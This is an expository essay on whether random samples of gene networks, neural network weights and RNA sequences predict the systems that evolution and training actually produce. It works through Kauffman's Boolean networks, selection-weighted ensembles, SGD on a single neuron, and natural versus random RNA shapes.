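# Using random samples to predict evolved and trained systems

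## Why use random samples to predict a system that was selected?

When scientists cannot analyse a system directly, they sometimes generate many random systems of the same kind, record what most of them have in common, and expect the real system to share those features. Physicists have reasoned this way about gases since the nineteenth century, the biologist Stuart Kauffman brought the method to genetics in 1969, and researchers now apply it to artificial neural networks. Cells and trained neural networks pose a difficulty that gases do not, because they are not random samples. Natural selection or training may have made them quite unlike the average system of their kind.

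Kauffman used random samples because he lacked better information. A cell's genes switch one another on and off, and the genes and these influences form its gene regulatory network. Bornholdt and Kauffman (2019) recall in *Ensembles, Dynamics, and Cell Types* that biologists in 1969 knew almost nothing about how these networks were wired, so a random network was the best guess available. Mapping a small part of a network would not have helped much. Kauffman (2004) points out in *A proposal for using the ensemble approach to understand genetic regulatory networks* that if someone modelled ten human genes in detail, other genes would almost certainly affect those ten, and the model would miss part of their behaviour.

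A biologist could estimate only how many genes there are, how many others regulate each one, and roughly what sort of rule they follow. Kauffman (1996), in *Chapter 20 "ORDER FOR FREE"*, describes asking whether anything resembling biology would happen in networks built at random to fit those estimates. He bet that it would, "on no good grounds whatsoever".

### Random Boolean networks

His model, the random Boolean network, has N genes, each either on or off. Each gene has K inputs, chosen at random from all the genes, including itself, and a randomly chosen logical rule that determines its next state from the current states of those inputs. All the genes update together at each time step. The wiring and the rules stay the same throughout.

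In a network of three genes, A, B and C, with two inputs each, the draw might give these rules. A turns on if B or C is on, B turns on if A is on and C is off, and C turns on if A and B are both on. Three digits show the states of A, B and C in order, so 110 means that A and B are on and C is off. From 110 the network goes to 111, then to 101, 100 and 010, and then back to 100. It then alternates between 100 and 010, because a given state always has the same successor. This loop is an attractor, a state or cycle of states that the network settles into and does not leave unless disturbed. The only other attractor is 000, which leads to itself. Seven of the eight possible states end in the loop.

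Kauffman proposed that attractors correspond to cell types. A liver cell and a nerve cell carry the same genes, but different genes are active in each. A network of 30,000 genes has 2^30,000 possible states, a number with about nine thousand digits, while Kauffman puts the number of human cell types at about 265. Attractors would explain this difference if nearly all states lead to a small number of them.

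We can list every network of three genes. Each gene has 3 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible rules, which makes 48 options per gene and 48³ = 110,592 networks. If each network is equally likely to be drawn, they form a random ensemble, which is a set of possible systems with a probability assigned to each. The assignment of probabilities is called the measure, and here it is uniform. There are too many networks of a thousand genes to list, so Kauffman sampled them. He drew a network, ran it, recorded properties such as the number and length of its attractors, and drew another.

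A large network with random wiring and random logic behaves chaotically when each gene has many inputs, as most people would expect. Its cycles grow so long that a cell would need many times the age of the universe to complete one. But with two inputs per gene, Kauffman found a median cycle length of about the square root of the number of genes, or roughly 173 states for 30,000 genes. He called this "order for free" and used it to make numerical predictions about real organisms, some of which later work overturned.

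The rule that takes a network's wiring to its attractors is a genotype-phenotype map, which assigns to each genetic sequence or network the form or behaviour it produces. Many genotypes usually produce the same phenotype. For example, suppose a mutation in the three-gene network makes B also turn on when C is on and A is off. The paths from two of the eight states change, but both attractors stay the same. A uniform random sample of genotypes is therefore not a uniform sample of phenotypes, because phenotypes that more genotypes produce turn up more often.

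### Why a selected network might still be typical

The method had precedents in physics. Jain, in *Attractors of a Random Networked Dynamical System Have Something to Say about Life*, traces it to Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs, who assumed that all microscopic arrangements of an isolated system consistent with its known energy, volume and number of particles are equally probable. Averages computed on that assumption match experiment. In the 1950s the physicist Eugene Wigner went further and described the energy levels of atomic nuclei with matrices of random numbers. Wigner's approach is closer to Kauffman's because it replaces a particular system that is too hard to calculate with an average over many imaginary ones.

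Neither case involves selection. Bornholdt and Kauffman remark that when James Clerk Maxwell derived the speeds of gas molecules, he did not have to worry that natural selection might have altered them. Kauffman does not claim that real gene networks are random after 3.8 billion years of evolution, but suggests that they may be more or less typical members of some class of networks, which selection has modified only to some degree. Alternatively, each may be a one-off design, finely tuned to its functions. He says that nobody knows which is true. If real networks turn out not to be typical, the ensemble can still serve as a null hypothesis, a baseline that biologists can use to see what selection has changed.

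Why expect the assumption to hold at all? Kauffman has offered two different reasons, and it matters which of them is at work.

One reason is that selection may be too weak to hold a population far from the typical. Kauffman argues in *The Origins of Order* (1993), in a passage transcribed for a mailing list in *SCI:BIO:Kauffman in a nutshell* (Leitl, 1997), that selection becomes less able to alter a system as the system grows more complex, so some of the order in organisms may reflect selection's failure. *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987), the source of the underlying argument, treats each genotype as a point whose neighbours are the genotypes one mutation away. A genome of 100,000 DNA letters has 300,000 neighbours, because each letter can change to any of three others. A population moves from neighbour to fitter neighbour until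 it reaches a local optimum, a genotype that no single mutation improves.

Kauffman and Levin find two limits to this climb. The first is that complex systems have many parts with conflicting requirements, so improving one part tends to make another worse. For a wide class of systems, the optima that a climbing population can reach therefore get closer to the average of the whole space as complexity rises. The second limit is mutation, which keeps pushing a population off whatever peak it has found. Longer genomes make this worse. At one copying error per 100,000 letters, about 37 percent of the copies of a 100,000-letter genome are free of errors, compared with about one in 22,000 for a genome ten times as long. At that length, the best genotype would need an enormous fitness advantage to stay common.

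These limits on selection still allow large departures from what is typical of random samples in whatever features matter most to survival. The limits also depend on the landscape picture, which Kauffman and Levin acknowledge has weaknesses because a genotype's fitness can change with the environment, how common the genotype is, and what other species are doing.

Kauffman's other reason applies even if selection is strong. Every system that selection can reach may share the feature, which leaves no system without it to select. His example is embryonic development. In random networks with two inputs per gene, a small disturbance usually leaves the network in its attractor, and the disturbances that do move it lead to only a few other attractors. If attractors are cell types, a fertilized egg can turn directly into only a few kinds of cell, and each of these into a few more, so development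 has to branch, as it does in every many-celled organism that grows from a fertilized egg. Kauffman asks whether selection was needed to produce this branching, or whether it is so deeply embedded in the networks open to evolution that it "shines through". He had put this more strongly in a lecture to philosophers of science, *The Sciences of Complexity and "Origins of Order"*, where he raises the possibility of an order that selection "cannot avoid" and concludes that the explanation would then lie in the statistics of the ensemble, not in the details of any organism's history.

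A lower mutation rate or stronger selection would weaken the argument from selection's limits, but would make no difference to a feature that every reachable system has. A random sample, however, can only support the claim that nearly every system has a feature, and the exceptions could include all the systems that work. Bornholdt and Kauffman describe a study by Lau, Ganguli and Tang of a model with 11 nodes that represents the control of cell division in yeast. Each of the 121 ordered pairs of nodes can have an activating link, an inhibiting link or none, which gives 3^121, or 5.39 × 10^57, possible networks. Of these, 5.11 × 10^34 go through the exact sequence of states that cell division requires, or about one network in 10^23. If all but one in 10^20 networks had some feature, a random sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain no exceptions. But the exceptions would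 outnumber the working networks a thousand to one, so every working network could lack the feature. Whether any of them do depends on how the feature is related to the function, which can't be determined from the feature's overall frequency.

Kauffman's own view of which ensemble to sample moved in this direction. In the next pages of the book, which Leitl (1997) also transcribed in *SCI:BIO:Kauffman in a nutshell (II)*, he suggests that selection first brings networks to the boundary between order and chaos, where behaviour is most flexible. On this view, further selection then cannot avoid the features typical of networks on that boundary. "Typical" now means typical of a subset that selection picked out, so a sample from all possible networks would give the wrong forecast.

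The philosophers Richard Burian and Robert Richardson raised a related point at the meeting where Kauffman gave his lecture. In *Form and Order in Evolutionary Biology* (1991), they credit him with a framework for asking precise questions about self-organization and selection. Their main question, to which they say they have no answer, is how his generic constraints, which hold across a whole ensemble, relate to local ones, such as the particular materials that organisms consist of, the accidental features of a lineage's body plan, and the local circumstances of adaptation.

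A random sample of all possible gene networks may be a poor guide to evolved ones, because a species starts from the network it inherited and tries variations on it, and what is common among those variations may be rare elsewhere. Kauffman's partial reply is to build refined ensembles, which include every known fact about real networks as a constraint and randomize only the rest. This improves the predictions but weakens them as evidence for generic order. Each added constraint moves part of the explanation from the ensemble to the particular history of life, and with enough constraints the ensemble would contain only the organism itself.

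### Random weights and trained networks

Machine learning has a close counterpart to Kauffman's problem. An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers usually set the weights with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's error on small batches of the training data. Large networks have too many weights for anyone to work out in advance where this will lead. But SGD normally starts from random weights, and a network with random weights already computes some function. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes. Like the map from genotypes to phenotypes, it assigns the same function to many settings. A researcher can therefore draw random networks, count how often each function appears, and use the counts as a guide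 to which functions training will find.

A single artificial neuron illustrates the reasoning. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, and it outputs +1 if the sum b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The values of b, w₁ and w₂ are drawn independently from the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs, and the neuron can compute 14 of them. Six of the 14 are simple. Two give a constant output, two copy one of the inputs, and two reverse one. Each of these six appears in 10.8 percent of draws. The other eight, which include AND (+1 only if both inputs are +1) and OR (+1 if at least one input is +1), appear in 4.4 percent each.

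In the language of Bayesian statistics these percentages are a prior, the probability of each function before any data come in. Now supply two training examples: the output should be +1 when both inputs are +1, and −1 when both are −1. Only four functions fit, namely copying x₁, copying x₂, AND and OR. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each function f once the data D are known:

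P(f | D) = P(D | f) P(f) / P(D)

Since the examples contain no noise, P(D | f) is 1 for a function that fits both examples and 0 for one that does not. Applying the rule is therefore the same as discarding the draws that don't fit and keeping the others in their original proportions to one another. The probabilities of copying x₁ and copying x₂ rise to 35.6 percent each, and those of AND and OR to 14.4 percent each.

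SGD adjusts weights instead of discarding failures, and it need not reproduce these proportions. For example, we can train the same neuron from Gaussian weights by gradient descent, with small steps, both examples in every batch, and the usual logistic loss, which keeps shrinking as the sum moves further in the right direction. In both examples x₁ equals x₂, so every step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount and the difference w₁ − w₂ stays at its starting value. Meanwhile b shrinks towards zero. On the two unseen inputs, the sums are b + (w₁ − w₂) and b − (w₁ − w₂), which have opposite signs once b is small enough. The neuron therefore ends up copying one input or the other, with equal probability, and never ends up computing AND or OR, which together hold 29 percent of the posterior.

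| Function | Random weights | Random weights that fit both examples | After long gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy x₁ | 10.8% | 35.6% | 50% |
| Copy x₂ | 10.8% | 35.6% | 50% |
| AND | 4.4% | 14.4% | 0% |
| OR | 4.4% | 14.4% | 0% |
| The ten others | 69.6% | 0% | 0% |

The columns are three different distributions, and treating one as another causes much confusion. The random ensemble is all the draws together. The conditioned ensemble is the draws that meet the standard, with their relative probabilities unchanged, and it equals the posterior when the standard is an exact fit to the data. The selected population is what the training process produces. In the yeast model, these correspond to the 5.39 × 10^57 possible networks, the 5.11 × 10^34 that can run cell division, and the few that evolution has produced.

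Comparing the random ensemble with the conditioned ensemble shows the effect of the criterion, the standard a system had to meet. In the example, the criterion raises the share of neurons that copy an input from 22 to 71 percent. Comparing the conditioned ensemble with the selected population at the same level of performance shows the effect of the search, which raises the share to 100 percent. The effect of the search depends on details that are not part of the criterion, such as when training stops. If training had stopped as soon as both examples fitted, some neurons would still compute AND or OR. Experiments are needed to determine how far SGD departs from the posterior in networks of realistic size.

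A frequency argument is an inference that a selected system has some property because most members of an ensemble have it. For the neuron, someone using the conditioned ensemble would have correctly guessed that it would copy an input, but someone using the random ensemble would have wrongly guessed that it probably would not. When does knowing what is common among random systems let us correctly predict the ones that evolution and training produce?

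## What does selection do to the statistics of a random ensemble?

The simplest kind of selection is a pass-fail standard, S. Suppose that a fraction p of the random ensemble meets S, and that all but a small fraction ε of the ensemble has some property. How common can these exceptions be among the systems that pass?

By the definition of conditional probability,

P(exception | S) = P(exception and S) / P(S)

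Exceptions that pass cannot outnumber exceptions in total, so the numerator is at most ε. The denominator is p. Therefore

P(exception | S) ≤ ε / p

A property is safe from the criterion if its exceptions are much rarer than success itself.

*Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype* (Kaneko and Kikuchi, 2020) gives a realistic value of p. Its model networks have 32 genes and 80 links, each of which activates or represses its target. One gene receives a signal and another provides the output. Fitness runs from 0 to 1 and is the difference in the output gene's activity when the signal is on and when it is off. Most random networks barely respond, and only about one in 10^16 has a fitness of at least 0.99.

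Suppose that p = 10^-16 and that the exceptions to some property have a frequency of 10^-18 in the random ensemble. Then at most 1 percent of the fit networks can be exceptions, so the ensemble predicts the property well. If the exceptions instead have a frequency of 10^-3, the bound is 10^13, which gives no information because no probability exceeds 1. Every fit network could then be an exception, as in the yeast model.

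Ordinary sampling rarely establishes that a property is safe in this sense. If n random draws contain no exceptions, a statistician can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that ε is below about 3/n. Getting that figure below p takes more than 3/p draws, which would include more than three successes on average, so a researcher could examine successful systems directly. The bound is therefore useful mainly when a proof or calculation shows that exceptions are rare, or when a researcher has a better way of sampling. Kaneko and Kikuchi used a random walk that changes one link at a time, and tuned the rule for accepting moves until the walk visited all fitness levels about equally often. They could then calculate how rare each level is from the tuning it needed.

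The bound is also a worst case, in which every exception passes. The exact expression is

P(exception | S) = ε × P(S | exception) / p

If exceptions pass at the same rate as everything else, P(S | exception) equals p and the share of exceptions stays at ε, however strict the standard. The share changes if the property affects success, which can happen even when the property isn't part of the definition of fitness. Kaneko and Kikuchi found an example in bistable networks, which can settle into either of two states under the same signal, depending on their history. Fitness in their model is defined without reference to bistability, but bistable networks first appear at a fitness of about 0.5, far above that of nearly all random networks, and their share rises to 100 percent as fitness approaches its maximum. A prediction based on a random sample would be a single stable state, which is wrong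 for essentially all the best networks.

### Selection by degrees

Natural selection usually acts by degree rather than by pass and fail. A slightly fitter genotype has slightly better prospects, and population size determines how much a slight advantage matters.

Consider a population whose members all carry the same genotype x. A mutation produces one individual with genotype y, whose descendants either die out or take over. In the Moran model, a standard model in which one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, a mutant r times as fit as the rest takes over a population of N with probability

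(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

For N = 1,000 and r = 1.01, a mutant with the new genotype takes over a population of the old one about once in 100 attempts. A mutant with the old genotype takes over a population of the new one about once in 2.1 million attempts. The ratio of the two probabilities is exactly r^(N−1), here about 20,750.

In the long run, jumps from x to y are as frequent as jumps from y to x. Let p(x) now stand for the probability of finding the population at genotype x, and μ(x) for what that probability would be if mutation acted alone. The balance between jumps then gives

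p(y) / p(x) = [μ(y) / μ(x)] × r^(N−1)

If F(x) is the natural logarithm of fitness, then r = exp(F(y) − F(x)), and the equation holds for every pair of genotypes if

p(x) = μ(x) exp(νF(x)) / Z

Here ν = N − 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Selection multiplies the weight of each genotype in the random ensemble by an exponential factor. At ν = 0 the factor is 1, so the random ensemble is unchanged. As ν grows, the fittest genotypes make up a larger and larger share of the ensemble.

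Yoh Iwasa introduced the approach in 1988, and *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) developed the analogy with thermodynamics, in which ν corresponds to inverse temperature. *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions* (Manhart, Haldane and Morozov, 2012) showed that every model in which the jumps balance leads to the same formula, with only ν differing. In the Wright–Fisher model, where each generation completely replaces the last, ν is about 2(N − 1). For organisms with two copies of each gene, *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution and the population size dependence* (Khatri and Goldstein, 2015) gives a ν of about 4Ne, where Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population with the same amount of random fluctuation. According to *Thermodynamics of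 evolution and the origin of life*, ν is proportional to population size only while the environment stays the same.

The formula assumes, among other things, that mutations are so rare that each one takes over the population or disappears before the next arises. For a stretch of 100 DNA letters in a population of 10,000, Manhart and colleagues' condition allows each letter to mutate at most once in about nine million copies. They have in mind stretches of under a thousand letters that recombination separates from the rest of the genome, and they exclude viruses. A regulatory network that spans a whole genome is well outside this range, so applying the formula to one is an extrapolation.

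Mutation rates must also be reversible, which means that mutation alone must not carry populations around a loop of genotypes more often in one direction than in the other. The population must have evolved long enough that its starting point no longer matters. The jumps in the Wright–Fisher model balance only approximately, but Manhart and colleagues calculate that the exponent is accurate to within 5 percent even when selection is so strong that one genotype is ten times as fit as another.

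### The same form as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule has the same form, with the prior in place of μ(x), the probability of the data under each hypothesis in place of exp(νF(x)), and P(D) in place of Z. A pass-fail standard is the special case in which the factor multiplying the prior is either 1 or 0, as it was for the single neuron.

In *The Price equation program*, Frank (2018) also writes a single round of selection as multiplying each type's frequency by its relative fitness. After k rounds without mutation, the frequencies are proportional to μ(x) exp(kF(x)). This is the same formula, with the multiplier of F now counting rounds of selection. Frank offers the wider unity between evolution, physics and inference as a conjecture, but this particular correspondence follows from elementary algebra.

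In *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025), Bauer, Bialek and colleagues derive the exponential differently. They find the most spread-out distribution of a system's parameters for a given average performance, and this distribution is again exponential in performance. The derivation doesn't involve populations or mutations, so it could apply to trained networks as well as organisms. But they expect real systems to follow the distribution only if there is no "mechanistic or historical constraint beyond the fitness itself", and evolution and training may not meet this condition because both have histories.

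For neural networks, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives a corresponding formula. Under certain conditions, SGD visits weights θ in proportion to exp(−nL(θ)/T), where n is the number of training examples and L is the average error plus a penalty on large weights that acts as a prior. The temperature T rises with step size and falls with batch size. Random variation between batches plays the same role as chance births and deaths in a finite population.

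### Which traits selection moves

Suppose we measure some trait T of each system, such as its number of links. Write ⟨T⟩ for the average of T under p(x). When ν rises by a small amount dν, exp(νF(x)) grows by the fraction F(x)dν and Z grows by the fraction ⟨F⟩dν. The probability of x therefore changes by p(x)[F(x) − ⟨F⟩]dν. Multiplying by T(x) and adding over all x gives

d⟨T⟩/dν = ⟨TF⟩ − ⟨T⟩⟨F⟩ = Cov(T, F)

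Selection changes the average of a trait at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with log fitness. If a trait is uncorrelated with fitness in the random ensemble, its average does not change, to first order, when selection begins.

If the trait is log fitness, F, the rate is the variance of F. Variance is never negative, so stronger selection never lowers average log fitness. Kinney (2026), in *Mount Fuji's stubby peak*, obtains the same result from the logarithm of Z, whose first and second derivatives with respect to ν are the mean and variance of F. *Evolution with recombination as a Metropolis-Hastings sampling procedure* (2022) derives a counterpart for whole populations of recombining genomes. The Price equation, Frank's starting point, gives a related identity for a single generation, in which selection changes a trait's mean by the covariance of the trait with relative fitness.

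This result holds only to first order, so a trait that has zero covariance with F can still become more or less common when ν is large. Take three equally common genotypes with log fitness −1, 0 and 1, where the first and last have the trait and the middle one does not. The trait's covariance with F is zero. Its share rises only from 66.7 to 66.8 percent at ν = 0.1, but it reaches 95 percent at ν = 3, because nearly all the weight is then on the fittest genotype, which has the trait. A trait keeps the same distribution at every ν only if it is independent of fitness in the random ensemble.

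Rare traits cause a worse problem. If a fraction q of the ensemble has a trait, scored as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the trait's covariance with F is q times the difference between the average F of members with the trait and the average F of the whole ensemble. When q is tiny, the covariance is usually tiny too, however closely the trait is associated with success. For example, a sample of random networks would probably contain no bistable ones, so bistability would appear to have zero covariance with fitness. Finding no correlation in a random sample therefore does not show that selection would not affect the trait.

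Even strong selection can leave much variation. Bauer and colleagues examined a model of three nerve cells that generate a feeding rhythm in crabs, with 20 parameters for the numbers of ion channels. They calculated how sharply the rhythm depends on each combination of parameters near the optimum. The sensitivities span a factor of about 10^10, so some combinations can vary a hundred thousand times as much as others for the same loss in performance. Under the exponential formula, selection would narrow the sensitive combinations first, and the random ensemble would still describe the insensitive ones reasonably well for much longer.

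### Frequency against fitness

If fitness depends only on the phenotype, all the genotypes that produce a given phenotype have the same fitness. Khatri and Goldstein sum the formula over those genotypes and find that a phenotype's probability is proportional to its frequency in the random ensemble times exp(νF).

Suppose that phenotype A has a frequency of 10^-2 and phenotype B has a frequency of 10^-6, but B is fitter by ΔF in log fitness. Then

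P(B) / P(A) = 10^-4 × exp(νΔF)

B is the more probable of the two only if νΔF exceeds ln(10^4), which is about 9.2. B must therefore be about 4.8 percent fitter in a Wright–Fisher population of 100, but only 0.046 percent fitter in a population of 10,000.

Frequency enters through its logarithm, while population size and fitness enter directly, so a frequency argument at equilibrium is much weaker than the raw frequencies suggest. Odds of 10^16 to 1 against a fit network, as in the model of Kaneko and Kikuchi, raise the threshold only to 36.8. In a population of 10,000, a fitness advantage of about 0.18 percent would overcome them. Frequency matters most in small populations and among phenotypes of nearly equal fitness, and has very little effect when the population is large and fitness differs appreciably.

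Iwasa combined the two influences into a single quantity, free fitness, which equals F plus 1/ν times the logarithm of the number of genotypes that produce the phenotype. The most probable phenotype has the highest free fitness, and it may be neither the fittest nor the one that the most genotypes produce.

The stretches of DNA that regulatory proteins bind to are a standard example. If a site has 10 letters, with one best letter at each position, only one sequence matches perfectly, but 30 have one mismatch and 405 have two. A random site has 7.5 mismatches on average. If each mismatch lowers log fitness by the same amount s, the formula gives an average of 2.9 mismatches at νs = 2 and 0.5 at νs = 4. Selection moves the site far from a typical random sequence, but some mismatches remain on average because imperfect sequences greatly outnumber the perfect one.

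Real proteins may show traces of this balance. In a review of genotype-phenotype maps, *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues note that natural proteins hold their folded shape by a margin equivalent to only a few hydrogen bonds, although much more stable proteins are possible. Some biologists have suggested that the margin is narrow because proteins need to be flexible. Another possible explanation is that sequences with poor stability vastly outnumber those with high stability, and selection only partly overcomes this imbalance. Simulations of protein evolution reproduce the narrow margin and show it widening with the logarithm of population size. This is good evidence that the balance can produce the pattern, though it does not rule out a benefit from flexibility.

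### What the formulas leave out

Two genotypes with the same fitness have equal exponential factors, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the random ensemble. At any one level of fitness, the formula therefore describes the conditioned ensemble exactly. The effects described so far in this section all come from the criterion, and the formula assumes that the search has no effect.

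Real searches move in small steps from a starting point, and these steps can favour some equally good systems over others. In the evolutionary simulations of Kaneko and Kikuchi, for example, highly fit networks withstood the loss of a link better than randomly sampled networks of the same fitness. Every new copy in those simulations received a mutation, so the assumption of rare mutations did not hold. Rao and Leibler (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics, evolutionary forces, and robustness*, show theoretically that fitness landscapes alone cannot describe some of the forces acting on an evolving population, and that one of these forces can make reproduction less sensitive to variation.

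SGD departs from its formula for other reasons. Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto showed in 2018 that the quantity in the exponent equals the training loss if and only if the noise in the training steps is equally strong in every direction, a result reported in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025). Real networks do not meet this condition. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that the noise varies with direction and with the current weights. SGD can also get stuck along flat directions of the loss, where a Bayesian learner would not.

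The finite size of the steps matters even when the loss is a simple bowl. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization of Nonconvex Functions* (2026) analyzes this case for curvature λ and step size η. The exponential formula predicts that each weight will fluctuate with variance η/(2λ), but the actual variance is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλ/2). At ηλ = 0.1 the excess is about 5 percent, and at ηλ = 1 the variance is double the prediction. The single neuron trained on both examples at every step was even further from the formula, because its training had no noise after the initial draw and the distribution of its final weights therefore depended entirely on where they started.

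A search may also stop, or its goal may change, long before it reaches equilibrium. In the two-phenotype example, the threshold of 9.2 assumes that the population has had time to move between A and B many times. If the population starts at A and the genotypes for B are rare, mutation may take a very long time to produce one, and until then B's fitness advantage has no effect, however large it is. Manrubia and colleagues describe this bias towards phenotypes that many genotypes produce as a non-steady-state effect, which an equilibrium calculation cannot capture. The bias weakens as evolution continues and rarer phenotypes have more chances to appear.

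## Why do natural RNA shapes resemble those of random sequences?

The bias towards phenotypes that many genotypes produce is easiest to measure in RNA. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of base, written A, C, G and U. Some RNA carries instructions for making proteins. Non-coding RNA acts directly, for example by speeding up a chemical reaction or controlling a gene, and how well it works depends largely on how the chain folds. Biologists can compare the many thousands of natural non-coding sequences in databases with millions of random sequences whose folds are predicted by computer. By several measures the natural and random molecules look much the same, which makes RNA the strongest biological case for frequency arguments.

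### From sequence to shape

RNA folds because its bases form pairs. G pairs with C, A pairs with U, and G sometimes pairs with U. The molecule's secondary structure, or shape, is the list of which positions pair with each other. For example, the sequence GGGGAAAACCCC can fold back on itself so that the four Gs pair with the four Cs to form a stem, with the four As as a loop at its end. Changing a letter in the loop usually doesn't change the shape, but changing a G in the middle of the stem to an A usually does.

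Most sequences can fold in more than one way. Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026), in *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, count an average of about 45 allowed structures for a sequence of 12 bases. Programs such as the Vienna package estimate a structure's free energy from laboratory measurements of small pieces, such as two adjacent pairs or a loop of a given size. They report the structure with the lowest free energy, which is the one the molecule spends the most time in. Long sequences have too many structures to list, so the programs find the best structure for every short stretch first and use those results to find the best structure for longer stretches. Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution of non-coding RNA*, cite a test in which a related program correctly predicted about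 73 percent of the base pairs in known structures. Such programs generally do better on short molecules.

Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, used this method to fold every sequence of 20 bases. There are about 1.1 × 10^12 of these sequences, but they fold into only 11,219 shapes, one of which has no pairs. The sequences are spread unevenly among the shapes, whereas an even spread would give each shape about 98 million. A third of all sequences form no pairs, and among the other shapes the number of sequences per shape varies by a factor of more than 10^10. The most common 5 percent of shapes account for 58 percent of all sequences.

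Some RNA shapes have many more sequences than others. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) suggests this may be because some positions in a genotype can change without affecting the phenotype. Each position where any letter will do multiplies the number of sequences for a shape by four, so ten such positions multiply it by about a million. The inequality grows with sequence length. At 55 bases there are about 4 × 10^12 possible shapes, and Dingle and colleagues estimate that 0.1 percent of them account for about three quarters of the sequences. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (2026) also reports bias when each sequence can adopt a range of structures, so the inequality is not an artefact of giving each sequence a single shape.

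### Random sequences and random shapes

Because far more sequences fold into some shapes than into others, "a random RNA" can mean two different things. We can draw a sequence at random and fold it, which favours the shapes that many sequences share, or draw from the list of possible shapes, which gives every shape the same chance. Mutation changes sequences, so drawing sequences is closer to how new variation arises.

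Dingle and colleagues compared natural RNA with random sequences and with random shapes. They took 7,327 fruit-fly sequences of 20 bases from a database of functional non-coding RNA, and a few hundred to about two thousand sequences at each of several lengths from 40 to 126. They folded each sequence and estimated how many sequences share its shape, then did the same for random sequences, usually 20,000 per length. Nobody can list every shape of a long molecule, so they inferred the distribution for random shapes by fitting a curve. They had checked that the same type of curve described the complete list at 20 bases.

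Natural molecules resembled random sequences much more closely than random shapes. At 126 bases, about 10^51.5 sequences typically fold into a shape found by drawing random sequences, compared with about 10^38.6 for a shape drawn from the full list of shapes. Natural molecules clustered around the larger number. They also matched random sequences in their number of stems. At 55 bases, random sequences most often have three stems, while random shapes average about ten.

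Natural RNAs are also about as robust to mutation as random sequences. For 504 natural sequences of 55 bases, Dingle and colleagues tried all 165 single-letter changes to each and counted how many left the shape intact. The natural molecules were considerably more robust than the average possible shape, but so are random sequences, because they tend to fold into shapes that many sequences produce, and such shapes tend to withstand mutation well. Selection for robustness is therefore not needed to explain the result.

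The match at 20 bases is weak evidence. About 34 percent of the fruit-fly sequences form no pairs, compared with 33 percent of random ones, and it is unclear how many of the fruit-fly molecules need a particular shape. If few do, the match shows only that unselected shapes look random. The data at 55 bases have a different weakness, because more than half of the entries were only putative functional RNAs identified by software. Dingle and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 213 molecules of 55 bases and 172 of 126 bases whose shape is known to matter, and the match held.

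The same program folded both the natural and the random sequences, so if it tended to give every sequence about the same number of stems, the two groups would agree whatever their true shapes were. To check for this, Dingle and colleagues took 214 natural structures that other researchers had determined by experiment. Most had a number of stems within one standard deviation of the average for random sequences of the same length, and far from the average for random shapes. An error in the software therefore can't account for the agreement on stems. The experimental structures don't provide the same check on robustness, because measuring robustness requires folding every mutant.

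### Which shapes occur in nature

Two collections of molecules can have the same average number of stems and still contain different shapes. Comparing full structures directly is difficult because each one rarely appears more than once in a database. Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, therefore grouped structures into coarser shapes that record how the stems are arranged but not details such as loop lengths. At each length, they compared 3,160 to 78,075 natural sequences with at least a million random ones. Ghaddar and Dingle (2023), in *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns*, later extended the comparison to 400 bases, using 30,000 random sequences per length. In the table, the rows up to 126 bases come from the earlier study, and the first two use a finer description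 of shape than the rest.

| Length in bases | Possible shapes (estimate) | Shapes found in nature | Of these, found in the random sample | Correlation of log frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10^4 | 18 | 18 | 0.92 |
| 55 | 10^7 | 63 | 63 | 0.93 |
| 70 | 10^6 | 16 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 85 | 10^8 | 25 | 24 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 10^9 | 35 | 35 | 0.95 |
| 126 | 10^12 | 68 | 68 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 10^21 | 575 | 397 | 0.89 |
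| 300 | 10^33 | 2,494 | 1,679 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 10^45 | 8,738 | 4,111 | 0.44 |

For RNAs up to 126 bases long, the random samples contained 224 of the 225 natural shapes, and shapes that were common among random sequences were also common in nature. The remaining shapes, of which there are up to a trillion possible, did not appear in the database.

Biases in the database can distort these frequencies. The clover-leaf shape of transfer RNA (tRNA), which helps cells build proteins, is much more common in the database than among random sequences. Dingle and colleagues attribute the excess to researchers having paid extra attention to tRNA, although some of it may be real, since all cells depend on these molecules. Many of the sequences also descend from common ancestors, so they are not independent results of evolution. But the pattern does not depend on the folding program alone, because Dingle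 and colleagues found similar results in a second database, Rfam, whose structures are inferred by aligning related sequences.

The evidence is weaker for longer molecules. The correlation drops to 0.44 at 400 bases, which Ghaddar and Dingle attribute to noise. This is plausible because there are so many possible shapes that most of the rarer ones appear once or not at all in a sample of 30,000. Such sparse sampling also means that nobody has yet shown that random sampling predicts how often natural shapes occur at that length.

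### The arrival of the frequent

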